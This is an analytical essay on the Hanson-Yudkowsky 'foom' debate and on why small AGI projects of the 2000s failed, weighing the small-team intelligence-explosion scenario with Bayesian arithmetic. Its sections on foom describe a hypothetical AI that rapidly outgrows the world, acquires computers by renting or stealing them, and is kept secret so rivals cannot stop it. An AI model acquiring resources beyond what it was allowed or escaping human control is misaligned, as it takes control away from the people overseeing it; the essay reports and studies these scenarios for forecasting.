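# What the failure of the 2000s AGI projects implies for small-team takeoff scenarios

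## How a small team was supposed to trigger an intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to learn and do the full range of mental tasks that people can. In the 2000s a handful of small teams tried to build one, and none succeeded. In the same years a few writers on AI argued that such a team, with ordinary computers and the right ideas, might build an AI that improved itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world before anyone could respond.

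The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned that a machine smarter than its designers would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a smarter successor, which could build a smarter one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement drives the explosion. An AI improves the process that makes AI better, and each gain helps produce the next.

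### The two debates

The main advocate of the small-team version was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its most persistent critic was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. They debated it in 2008, mostly in November and December, on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a transcript of a later in-person debate, and a summary by the writer Kaj Sotala.

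Hanson opened the November exchange with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company plans to improve a set of tools that help improve one another, and to keep the gains to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working, and why anyone who doubted UberTool should believe the same story about a small team's AI.

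Yudkowsky and Hanson met again to debate at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, in June 2011, according to the discussion site LessWrong. Yudkowsky defended the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. He led Hanson by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and trailed by 32 to 33 afterwards, with twenty fewer people holding an opinion. Hanson remarked later that people could probably infer little about him from the result, since contrarians usually win such debates.

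At Jane Street, Yudkowsky described the version of the scenario that people remember, which he called "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. He pictured a group much like the "wannabe AI programming teams" of the time, with the same aim as the existing AGI projects. The team gains some new deep insights, combines them with what other scientists have published, and works in its basement for a while until it produces an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

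The scenario was modeled on the teams of the 2000s, so their fate bears on it. Yudkowsky did not expect those teams to succeed as they were, though he expected the winner to look like them. In 2008 he wrote that when researchers of the time pushed on their AGI designs, mostly nothing happened, because they lacked insight. This view of the winner also entered the strategic thinking of his institute, MIRI. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he had little hope of handing safety results to an unknown AGI project on the brink of destroying the world, but he added that the work did not necessarily have to happen "in MIRI's basement".

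### What "foom" meant

The debaters used "foom" to mean a rapid, local rise of one AI from weak to far more capable than everything else. In the original scenario, this took weeks or less. Hanson restated Yudkowsky's claim as an AI going from unimportant to world-conquering in roughly a week, with its capability growing by some twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings.

Yudkowsky objected to the numbers. He answered that programmers might need years to push an AI up to the critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology, and by more after that. His argument would still hold, he said, if the foom took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

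The case for such speed starts from compound interest. If a bondholder spends the interest each year, the total interest collected grows linearly, y = m·t. If the bondholder reinvests it, growth follows dy/dt = m·y, whose solution is the exponential y = e^(m·t). Yudkowsky thought that human knowledge already grew roughly exponentially, even though human brains stayed the same. An AI that used its discoveries to rewrite its own ways of thinking would get better at making discoveries, so its knowledge should grow more steeply than any curve in the historical record.

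He did not claim that every self-modifying program takes off. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up once, but repeating the process brings no further gain. Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's AI system that could revise its own rules of thumb, made some useful changes to itself and then stalled.

Yudkowsky distinguished the two outcomes using a number from nuclear physics, k, which is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. For an AI, k is the number of further improvements each improvement makes possible. If k is 0.5, one improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two. If k is above 1, the chain keeps growing. He concluded that a self-improving AI should either stall or explode, because improvement at a pace humans could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

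Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, and the result is usually ordinary exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model that includes only two of these factors and leaves out diminishing returns can show growth going to infinity.

Judging by earlier transitions, Hanson thought the next one might cut the world economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. But he doubted that this growth would be local, and called locality the real sticking point. In a local takeoff, the growth happens inside one project, which leaves everyone else behind. In a global takeoff, many developers and many specialized AIs trade skills and components, and the whole AI economy accelerates together.

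### Architecture and content

Hanson and Yudkowsky traced much of this disagreement to their different views of what makes a mind powerful. Hanson defined a system's architecture as its most important, least modular features, and its content as its small modular ones. In other words, architecture is the general design by which a system learns and thinks, while content is its knowledge and skills, whether people entered them by hand or the system learned them from data or its own practice.

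Hanson thought content mattered more than design, and he compared minds to cities. New York has many design faults, such as badly placed roads and subways. But a better-designed city in the desert would still attract few people, because New York's value comes from the many people there doing particular things. He thought minds similarly work because they hold many useful routines and facts.

Yudkowsky compared intelligence to a car, a machine with a design and a function. As evidence, he noted that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as humans and some skills that humans lack, such as fishing for ants with a branch, but that these skills give them no advantage in any scientific field. He argued that a small difference in design had left them unable to compete with humans. Hanson answered that the human advantage was culture, the ability to pass on and accumulate insights, and that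 it required no great change in the brain.

Both men blurred the line they had drawn between architecture and content. Yudkowsky held that intelligence was mostly architecture and that architecture was mostly deep insights. Yet he also described architecture as a kind of knowledge, such as knowing to look for causal structure in the world, which sounds much like content. Hanson said at Jane Street that he would use "content" for most of what could make a head more powerful, where Yudkowsky might use "architecture", and that a million little pieces of architecture amount to content.

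As Hanson uses the terms, whether something counts as "architecture" or "content" depends partly on how many pieces it comes in, so the dispute between the two is about the size of the pieces. He framed it that way himself a few days after the debate, writing that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights were.

### Five conditions

Five requirements for the small-team scenario recur in their exchanges, though neither man listed them. The following sections test each in turn.

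1. A few insights must be enough. At Jane Street Yudkowsky thought that one or two architectural advances of the right kind might do, though he also guessed that about ten insights were still missing from the understanding of intelligence. Hanson tried some arithmetic. Suppose researchers find twenty deep insights and each makes the system twice as effective. Together they multiply its power by 2^20, or about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough to overtake the world.

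2. A small group must find those insights first. Yudkowsky expected the first AI that really worked to be a one-off prototype from a research project, built partly on published ideas. His own institute, he told the audience to laughter, planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish theirs. Hanson replied that the odds depend on how many insights matter. If one team holds thirty that its rivals lack, and the rivals hold thirty that it lacks, nobody is far ahead. A single decisive idea is much more likely to sit with one team for a while.

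3. The team's hardware must suffice. In 2008 Yudkowsky suspected that a mind roughly as formidable as a human one could run on a desktop computer of the day, perhaps even on one from 1996, and he admitted that he had no real numbers behind this. In 2011 he spoke of a large computing cluster, which is a very different budget. He also expected a working AI to get more machines for itself by renting or stealing them. Hanson's answer was that rival teams had the same computers in their basements. Too little hardware could rule the scenario out, but enough of it would give no team an edge over the others.

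4. The system must absorb or generate content very fast. A new AI in a basement starts out knowing almost nothing, and Hanson thought it would stay hopelessly behind unless it could somehow inherit what people already know. Yudkowsky's answer was the internet, plus speed. If a machine could do what a brain does a million times faster, it would fit a year of thinking into about thirty-one seconds. He accepted how much hung on this: if no system could produce content much faster than human civilisation has, the foom scenario "does go out the window".

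5. The gains must stay local. Here Yudkowsky drew directly on the AGI projects around him. The designs he had seen at AGI conferences differed so much that he could hardly imagine two of them exchanging what they had learned, so an AI's improvements to itself would stay where they were made. Hanson expected a mature AI industry to develop common standards, as the car industry did, and he expected secrets to leak as they do elsewhere. The two did agree that, with all other speeds held constant, a faster jump is more likely to be a local one.

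Yudkowsky described his case for a sudden leap as a disjunction, meaning that he gave many separate reasons to expect one and not all of them had to be true. That is fair for the leap itself, since a burst of extra computing power might carry an AI over the threshold without any new idea. But a small team has fewer alternative routes. If the leap takes thousands of insights or billions of dollars of hardware, some AI may still make it, but a small team is unlikely to build that AI.

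### The odds they gave

In November 2008, Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that one hand-coded AI would go from "nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful" all at once and with no advance sign. Yudkowsky, he wrote, "seems to put it as over 10%". Sotala repeated both figures in his summary. "Hand-coded" distinguishes the AI from a brain emulation, a computer model made by scanning a human brain, which Hanson thought more likely to come first.

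That second figure is therefore Hanson's reading of Yudkowsky, although Sotala's summary gives it as Yudkowsky's own estimate. In the reply that Hanson and Yudkowsky printed beneath the post, Yudkowsky credited the idea to Good and did not dispute the number. His own estimate was probably well above 10%, since at Jane Street he spoke of "very strong reason to believe" that the explosion would be local.

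A small team in a basement could bring about the event as Hanson worded it, but so could a company with thousands of staff and huge computing clusters. Because the small-team scenario is only one way for the event to happen, neither man could consistently give it a higher probability than the event itself, and either might have given it a much lower one. The estimate excludes brain emulations. Hanson admitted that a sudden local jump was easier to imagine with those, because an emulation that is almost right does not work at all, and one that is right could be copied at once if computing were cheap by then.

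Hanson did not treat a chance below 1% as a reason to ignore the danger. In his opening at Jane Street, he granted that Yudkowsky might be right, that somebody should be working on the possibility, and that Yudkowsky seemed a good person to do it. But he worried that the story was so attractive that other disruptive scenarios, such as brain emulation, were getting too little attention.

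## What the AGI projects of the 2000s promised and what became of them

When Yudkowsky pictured a team in a basement, he was thinking of a small circle of people, many of whom knew one another. Around 2001 several AI researchers decided it was time to return to their field's original aim of building a machine that thinks, and agreed to write a book about it. Three of them, Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss, coined the term "artificial general intelligence" for its title in 2002, as Voss and Jovanović recall in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023). The book came out in 2006, and a workshop that year drew around 40 researchers, according to *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction that the computer scientist Pei Wang still updates.

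The leaders of six of the best-known projects declared general intelligence as their goal, and their teams did much of the work between about 1998 and 2010. These criteria exclude Cyc, a large knowledge-building project that began in 1984, and university models of human psychology such as Soar. The six teams ranged from little more than one researcher to a company of 130, so "small" describes them only loosely.

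Most of the evidence comes from the founders. The fullest account is Goertzel's *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), written a week after his company, Webmind, closed. Voss's *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002) describes the prototype at his company, Adaptive A.I., but gives no headcount, budget or target year. The Timelines wiki has a detailed chronology of the Singularity Institute, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

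| Project and leader | Dates | People and money | Promise or forecast | What it demonstrated | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webmind (Ben Goertzel) | 1998–2001 | 130 staff at peak; total funding not found | Human-level intelligence by mid-2002 | Products for market prediction and sorting text; an AI engine too slow to teach | Closed |
| Novamente and OpenCog (Goertzel) | Novamente from 2001, OpenCog from 2008 | A few dozen unpaid staff in 2001; an institute grant in 2008, amount not found | An "excellent chance" of reaching AGI; target year not found | A large body of software, later open-source | OpenCog active in 2020; later state not found |
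| Adaptive A.I. (Peter Voss) | From the early 2000s | Headcount and funding not found | AGI abilities "in the foreseeable future"; target year not found | A prototype on one PC, aimed at animal-level learning | Voss was at a later company, Aigo, in 2023 |
| NARS (Pei Wang) | From 1995 | An academic project led by Wang | Wang treats any predicted year as personal opinion | A reasoning system whose ideas Webmind borrowed | Among the current approaches on Wang's list |
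| Numenta (Jeff Hawkins) | From 2005 | A private company | Machine intelligence modeled on the brain's neocortex | Grok, a commercial data product | Its design is on Wang's list of active projects |
| Seed AI (Singularity Institute) | 2000–2003 | Three founders; early budgets not found | Target of 2010, preferably 2005 | No AI; an unfinished programming language | Never built; the institute now wants AI development to stop |

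### Four kinds of failure

None of the six projects produced AGI. One closed, two turned to commercial products, two carried on for decades, and one never built its system.

Goertzel started Webmind, the one project that closed, with five co-founders and enough family money to last a few months. He planned to fund the thinking machine by using parts of it to predict financial markets from the news. A Wall Street Journal column brought in wealthy readers as investors, venture capital followed in 1999, and the staff grew to 130 people, including 60 in Brazil.

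His design treated the mind as a population of small software agents that look for patterns in one another. During 1999 he believed that real intelligence was very close, but then decided that his team had to rewrite the core of the system from scratch. At the end of 2000 he again believed they were almost there. Early in 2001 the team finished version 0.5, the first to run all the modules together across many machines. It had hundreds of interacting settings, which made it very hard to tune. It also ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously, and too slowly for the experiments needed to find the right settings.

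Webmind Inc. had scheduled its engine for completion in mid-2002, when, according to the company's announcement of its likely bankruptcy, the engine was to show "true human-level intelligence". Webmind closed on April 2, 2001. Goertzel considered the engine three-quarters finished. One of his engineers had just rewritten the critical parts of a 750,000-line program in about 5,000 lines, and he expected such changes to speed it up by several orders of magnitude. Another employee went home to Bulgaria to build a thinking machine alone, which he said would take three months.

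A handful of Americans and a few dozen Brazilians kept working on the engine without pay, and the project became Novamente. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the AGI book, Pennachin and Goertzel gave Novamente an "excellent chance" of achieving AGI. But they also wrote that no approach in the book had been "terribly successful yet", and that in ten years AGI might still be hypothetical or might have come from methods unrelated to any in the book.

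In 2008 Novamente donated its code to OpenCog, an open-source project that also received a grant from the Singularity Institute. Goertzel had become the institute's director of research in 2007. He stepped down in 2010, after the institute had lost interest in OpenCog, but the project was still active a decade later. By then he had pursued this line of work for more than twenty years, counting from Webmind.

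Wang's NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) has had longer to develop, since it dates back to his 1995 doctoral thesis. It uses a logic he devised for reasoning under uncertainty. Wang was also Webmind's first paid employee, and Goertzel took many of Webmind's ideas from him. Whether NARS failed depends partly on what Wang was trying to build. He designed it on the view that a general system must be able to try any problem it can represent, but need not solve everything that people can. A program could meet that standard and still be far less capable than a person, so NARS might count as AGI in Wang's sense but not in the usual one.

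Numenta and Adaptive A.I. turned to commercial products. Numenta's founders wanted to reproduce the workings of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, in a design called Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM), and the company sold a product based on it. Wang still lists HTM as an active AGI project, so selling a product did not mean giving up the research. The commercial work at Voss's company, Adaptive A.I., was chiefly automated agents for customer calls. Webmind's veterans also turned to commercial work. In June 2001, Goertzel was seeking money for a company in which about a dozen of them would analyze genetic data (*Cognitive Bioscience*, 2001).

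The first steps were modest. Voss's early prototype ran on a single PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 megabytes of memory. He planned to test it in simple virtual worlds, where it would watch a building for alarms, name objects on request and explore a maze. He admitted that other programs had done all of these things many times. The novelty would be one system learning all of them without being programmed for each one. He left language, logic and abstract thought for later because he believed they grow out of the same basic abilities.

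### The institute that never built its AI

In January 2000, before the Singularity Institute existed, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed creating a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and redesigns itself until it is more intelligent. Yudkowsky set a deadline of 2010, and preferably 2005, because he feared that nanotechnology might destroy humanity first. He did not think these were the most likely dates.

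That first plan needed more than a small team. Yudkowsky thought a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. He wanted volunteers to develop the core design as open-source software, and an AI industry to grow up around it and do much of the remaining work. He wrote that the content should be "distributed across the shoulders of a planet". Eight years later, Hanson made a similar argument against him.

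Yudkowsky changed his mind within months. By the time he and Brian and Sabine Atkins had founded the institute in July 2000, he thought that better ideas about seed AI might let a private team build one with fewer resources, and the open-source industry became a fallback. In January 2001, he told a mailing list that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers (Yudkowsky 2001, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*).

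The work did not get far. In August 2001, *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky 2001) gave the first two milestones. The parts of the AI would have to work separately, and then they would have to produce a single thought together, with the programmers arranging every step in advance. The institute had also begun work on Flare, a new programming language for the project. Singularity Institute (2001) still described Flare as a proposal, and the institute canceled it in 2003.

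Yudkowsky had already stopped by then. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls looking again at his early designs in late 2002 and realizing that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have ended in disaster. He had no code that was about to run. He concluded that he had to say "I don't know how to do this yet", which he thought was very hard to admit among AGI researchers, who gave credit for code and startups.

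The institute turned most of its research to alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals compatible with human values. But in its tax filings from 2007 to 2009, it still listed developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI as its main purpose. The institute, now called MIRI, wants all AI development to stop until somebody solves alignment.

When Yudkowsky told Hanson in 2008 that the AGI projects of the day lacked insight, he was speaking partly from experience. His own project had failed at an earlier stage than Webmind, which had a system to run.

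### Did any of them improve itself?

None of the six teams has shown a system improving its own design, even briefly. Voss divided self-improvement into two stages. Programmers would first write the basic skills that let the system gather knowledge. Later the system would understand its own design well enough to improve it deliberately, but this stage remained a plan. Goertzel's team worked out how Webmind's engine might learn small programs to guide its own actions, but the money ran out before the team got the engine to learn language through experience.

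The nearest claim comes from the developers of AERA, another AGI design on Wang's list but not one of the six. They describe AERA as the only working system that achieves "bounded recursive self-improvement", meaning that it builds increasingly useful models of its experience within limits its designers impose. Such learning can make later learning easier, but it falls well short of the repeated redesign that the small-team scenario requires.

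In 2000 Yudkowsky named Eurisko, then about twenty years old, as the best existing example of a seed AI. The AGI teams of the following decade did not produce a better one. Yudkowsky's argument about chain reactions starts from a system that can make useful improvements to itself, and none of these teams built one. Their failures are therefore evidence about whether a small team can reach the starting point of an intelligence explosion, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after that.

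### The founders' explanations

Goertzel gave several reasons for Webmind's collapse. An overseas media company pulled out of a multimillion-dollar investment at the last minute, after eight months of negotiation. The technology market had crashed, and many of Webmind's likely customers had stopped buying. He also blamed the company's own marketing and its failure to turn the AI into an attractive product. He did not think the research could have gone much faster, and he wished he had raised five years of funding at the start.

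These reasons explain why the company closed, but not why its engine was still too slow to teach after three years of funded work. Money had not been especially hard to find for most of that time. Webmind raised its funds during the internet boom, when one of its backers was pitching it to others as "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see". Five years of funding from 1998 would have carried it into 2003, beyond its own deadline. The work did continue past 2003 as Novamente and did not produce AGI, but far fewer people were working on it, so nobody knows what the full team would have achieved.

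Voss's explanation changed little in two decades. In 2002 he argued that researchers had mostly abandoned AGI, rather than really trying it and finding it impossible. In his caricature of the field, 80% of AI researchers do not believe in general intelligence, 80% of the rest do not believe machines can reach the human level any time soon, 80% of those who remain work on narrow projects anyway, and 80% of those still left have a poor theory. That leaves one researcher in 625.

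In 2023 Voss and Jovanović complained that focused AGI development "has not been well funded or promoted". Their short explanation for why AGI did not yet exist was that no project had combined the right theory with enough money. They did not think hardware was a major obstacle, and they considered it extremely unlikely that large language models would grow into AGI with minor improvements.

The complaint about money has some merit. Voss warned in 2002 that it would take "very substantial resources" to scale a system up to human level, so he did not invent the excuse afterwards. But he also promised that the early stages would be cheap. He said that existing hardware was good enough and that moderate prototypes would prove the concept and lead to many practical applications. A shortage of money might explain why nobody built his full-scale system, but it is a weaker explanation for why nobody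 built a prototype good enough to attract that money.

The complaint also depends on what counts as AGI work. Voss and Jovanović acknowledged that DeepMind and a few other large efforts were "nominally" pursuing AGI, but did not count them as focused on it. Anyone who thinks those laboratories are on a workable path will conclude that AGI research has had a great deal of money, and that the money went to other designs.

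These excuses are a problem for the small-team scenario even if they are correct. If Goertzel and Voss had sound designs and failed only for lack of funds, then a good design was not enough, and a team with ordinary resources could not have finished the job. Yudkowsky's explanation for his own failure, that he did not know how to build an AI, is less of a problem because someone who did know might be able to do it cheaply.

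### Counting the projects

A longer list of AGI projects covers a later period. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has twice tried to identify every active AGI project in the world. Its first survey, in 2017, found 45. Its second, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), found 72.

Most of the increase came from better searching. For the second survey, the researchers added a database of companies, a site where programmers share code, and suggestions from readers. This let them identify 70 projects that had been active in 2017, instead of 45. By 2020, 13 of those 70 were no longer active and 15 others had joined the list, so the real growth over the three years was from 70 to 72.

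The 2020 list includes OpenCog, NARS and HTM, but the rest of the group is very different from the teams of the 2000s. About half of the 72 projects were in private companies. The projects ranged from tiny startups to DeepMind, OpenAI and two large brain-research projects in Switzerland, and the largest had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. The count of 72 leaves out projects that said they were working on AGI but showed no other sign of it.

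A survey of active projects also misses those that have already ended. Webmind, for example, had shut down sixteen years before 2017. About 19% of the projects became inactive between 2017 and 2020. At the same rate, roughly half of the projects running in 2007 would have ended by 2017. This estimate is rough, since nobody made a comparable count in 2007, but it suggests that the surveys are a poor guide to how many teams tried and failed in the 2000s. A project could also stay on the list for years without getting any closer to AGI.

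### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, the most successful company to come out of this circle, in London in 2010, with general intelligence as its declared goal. Legg had worked for Goertzel at Webmind and co-written part of Voss's 2002 paper, and he was one of the three people who coined the term "AGI".

Legg had also objected, in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, to the strategy of solving the safety problem before building a powerful AGI. He thought that safety researchers would miss important things without a concrete design. He also expected their work to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that put safety first would probably not win the race.

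DeepMind also shared backers with the Singularity Institute. The investor Peter Thiel had matched $100,000 in donations to the institute in a fundraiser that ended in early 2006, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped match up to $125,000 in another at the end of 2010. Both men became early investors in DeepMind. By the time Google bought the company in January 2014, it reportedly had more than $50 million in funding and at least 50 staff. The reported price ranged from about $400 million to more than $600 million.

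DeepMind also took a different technical approach from Goertzel's. Goertzel had tried to assemble a complete mind from many specialized modules, and found that he could not run it fast enough to teach it. DeepMind's researchers combined neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In 2013 they showed that a single design could learn seven Atari games from the screen images and the score, and play three of them better than an expert human.

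Games also gave them a clear measure of progress. Voss had complained in 2002 that AGI researchers had no agreed tests, which made it hard to tell whether a system was improving. With a game, researchers can see from the score within hours whether a change has helped. They also have something to show investors long before the system is generally intelligent.

DeepMind's early years are the best evidence from this group that a small team pursuing AGI could do important work, but they are not an example of the small-team takeoff scenario. The Atari programs learned to play games but did not redesign themselves. The company then did its best-known work with Google's money and computers, including AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's strongest players at the board game Go in 2016. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues ranked DeepMind among the four largest AGI projects in the world, and in 2023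 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

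## How much the failures can prove

A skeptic could read the failures of the 2000s AGI projects as proof that no small team will ever set off a foom, while an advocate could blame bad luck or bad timing. Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed the question in two short comments on December 7, 2008, near the end of their blog debate.

In an essay, Yudkowsky compared AI researchers to alchemists, who memorized what acids do and complained that the Philosopher's Stone was hard to make, without realizing that they lacked chemistry. Hanson answered in the comments, later reprinted with the essay, that some systems are just a mass of details. He said that anyone counting on future insights has to ask how often they come and how many the job needs, and that the track record so far "doesn't look especially encouraging". Yudkowsky replied that people should first ask whether compact insights exist, and only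 then ask, separately, how soon anyone will find them and how large a group that will take.

The AGI projects' failure to find a compact insight is decent evidence that such an insight is hard for teams like theirs to find, but much weaker evidence that none exists. Alchemists failed for centuries even though chemistry was there to be discovered. Still, the small-team scenario requires both that the insight exists and that a small team can find it, so it fails if finding the insight takes ten thousand researchers.

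### A worked example

The usual tool for a problem like this is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. By Bayes's theorem, the odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) explains that evidence shifts belief toward hypotheses in proportion to how likely they made that evidence.

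Suppose ten independent projects tried to build AGI, which allows for a few teams besides the six best-known. If the small-team view is right, each project had some chance p of success; if it is wrong, each had almost no chance, and all ten were practically certain to fail.

Suppose the small-team view gives each of the ten projects a chance p = 5% of succeeding. The probability that all ten fail is then 0.95^10, or about 0.60. If failure is certain when the view is false, the likelihood ratio is 0.60 to 1. Someone who started at even odds should now give the small-team view a probability of 0.60 / (0.60 + 1), or about 37%. Other values of p give very different results.

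| Chance of success per project (p) | Probability that all ten fail | Belief after ten failures, from 50% | Belief after six failures, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 47% | 48% |
| 5% | 0.60 | 37% | 42% |
| 20% | 0.11 | 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.5% |

The bottom row roughly matches the founders' own estimates. Pennachin and Goertzel gave Novamente an "excellent chance", and Webmind had a completion date. If "excellent" means at least 50%, and if such claims were generally reliable, ten failures in a row would happen at most about once in a thousand tries. A founder could reply that only his own design had good odds, in which case only his own failure counts against him. But an outsider in 2002 could not tell which founder was right, and could see only that confident founders kept failing.

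Ten failures lower a 50% belief in a modest version of the view, with p = 1%, only to 47%. Yudkowsky's position in 2008 implied an even lower p, close to zero, for the existing teams, because he thought they lacked the necessary insight and would get nowhere. Their failures are therefore evidence neither for nor against that position. They do count against his belief in January 2001 that he had worked out how to build the AI himself.

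If each project has a 1% chance of success, it takes 69 projects to reach even odds of at least one success. An advocate who responds to the failures by assuming a low chance per project must therefore expect a long wait or a great many teams, or explain why later teams will have better chances than the early ones did.

No advocate ever stated a value of p, so the calculation has to allow for a range. A commenter on the essay *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* warned that results can depend heavily on such assumptions, in ways that are easy to miss, and the result here does depend heavily on the range chosen. Ten failures cut a 50% belief to about 8% if p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, but only to about 38% if p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10%.

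We can also ask how large p could be without making the record very surprising. The probability of ten failures falls to 5% when p is about 26%, so 26% is the 95% upper bound. Even ten clean failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of one in four. For six projects the bound is 39%. A common shortcut is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* discusses in connection with what a count of zero can show. If something has not happened in n trials, the rule puts the upper bound at 3/n. For ten projects that gives 30%, which is a little too high because the rule works best with larger samples.

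### When one cause sinks every project

The example overstates the evidence by treating the projects like separate coin tosses, because real projects can fail for the same reason. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* uses a medical test to illustrate this. A sick patient who gets a false negative will probably get another one from the same test, so the doctor learns little from repeating it and more from a different kind of test.

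Suppose each project has a 20% chance of success. If the chances are independent, the probability that ten projects all fail is 0.11, and ten failures lower belief from 50% to 10%. Now suppose instead that all the teams needed the same ingredient, such as fast enough computers, and would all succeed if they had it. If there was a 20% chance that the ingredient was available in the 2000s, each project still has a 20% chance of success, but the probability that all ten fail is 0.80. Belief then falls only to 44%, the same as after a single failure.

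The truth probably lies between these extremes. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the ingredient was available and, if it was, each team had a 40% chance of making it work. Each project's overall chance is still 20%, but all ten fail about half the time, so belief falls to 33%.

Several of the projects shared people and ideas, and all of them used the computers of the same decade. Their designs differed widely, though, so it is unlikely that one design mistake caused them all to fail. They could still all have failed because they lacked computing power or data, or because every design was missing the same idea.

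Nobody can say exactly how many independent trials the six projects amount to, but three is a reasonable guess. For three trials, the 95% upper bound on p is 63%. With so few trials, the failures rule out the founders' optimism but very little else.

### Four explanations that all predict failure

People who accept that the teams failed for a shared reason still disagree about whether that reason was a lack of content, contributors, a key insight or compute. Each explanation makes failure nearly certain, so the likelihood ratio between any two is about 1. Someone who thought in 1998 that compute was the most likely obstacle has no reason to change their mind just because the projects failed, and ten more failures of the same kind would not settle the question either.

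The explanations also overlap. A dozen people cannot gather as much content as a thousand can, and a better idea can let the same computer do much more. How plausible the small-team scenario remains depends on which explanation is right. If the teams lacked only compute, cheaper computers could later bring AGI within a small team's reach, but they will not help a team of twelve if AGI needs thousands of contributors.

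To choose among the explanations, one has to look at how the systems got stuck and at what worked afterwards.

| What was missing | How the systems should have stalled | What should have worked later |
|---|---|---|
| Content | They ran properly but knew too little to learn quickly | Similar designs, once they held far more knowledge |
| Contributors | They had more parts than the team could finish, connect and tune | Large communities sharing tools and components, ahead of isolated teams with similar ideas |
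| Insight | More knowledge, staff or hardware made little difference | A new idea, soon after someone found it, even with few people and modest machines |
| Compute | Sound methods ran too slowly to train or test | Old ideas on much faster machines |

Webmind's record fits more than one row of the table. Its engine was too slow to teach, which looks like a shortage of compute. But Goertzel expected a rewrite of the code to speed it up enormously, and if he was right, much of the problem was in the software. Nobody could tune the engine's hundreds of interacting settings, which suggests either that the team had too few people or that the design needed rethinking.

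NARS and OpenCog provide a better test because people worked on them for decades, during which computers became far faster. If the designs had lacked only speed, they should have become AGIs as the hardware improved, but neither did in the usual sense of the term. This makes it less likely that the designs were sound and merely slow. It does not rule that out, since neither project ever had the computing budget of a large laboratory.

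Later successes are more informative than the failures. DeepMind is the obvious example, but its researchers chose a different method from Goertzel's and then, within a few years, got money and computers from Google. We therefore can't tell from its success alone how much was due to insight and how much to compute. The most useful comparisons change one thing at a time, for example by running the same method with different amounts of compute, or a new method with the same amount as an old one.

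### Which cases to count

The argument so far has assumed that the AGI projects of the 2000s are the right cases to count. Forecasters call a group of comparable cases a reference class, and they take the "outside view" when they predict from its record and set aside the details of the case at hand.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, accepted that the outside view works well for some problems. In one experiment, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students who expected to hand in essays ten days early handed them in one day early, as they had in the past. He argued that a forecaster can rely on such records because each new case is like another draw from the same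 barrel.

Yudkowsky thought that self-improving AI was a different sort of problem, and he complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the reference class that suits its conclusion. Hanson compared advanced AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and predicted another jump in the growth rate. A LessWrong contributor compared it with prophecies of a new world, which by his count had never come true. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would compare it with the origin of life and the start of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too cautious. People would know which comparison was apt only afterwards.

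Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single extrapolation. He thought the inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well experience supports the concepts a forecaster uses. He suggested examining the track record of concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky preferred to drop the labels, list the bare events, and ask how much can be inferred from them about the future event.

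The AGI projects do fairly well on Yudkowsky's test. Stated without labels, the facts are that about six teams tried to program general intelligence on the computers of the time, and none produced a system that redesigned itself. Because these were direct attempts at the thing in question, they are better evidence than farming or prophecy. They provide considerable evidence about a seventh team of the same kind in 2010, but much less about a later team with far faster machines and a large library of published methods, because that team would belong to a different reference class.

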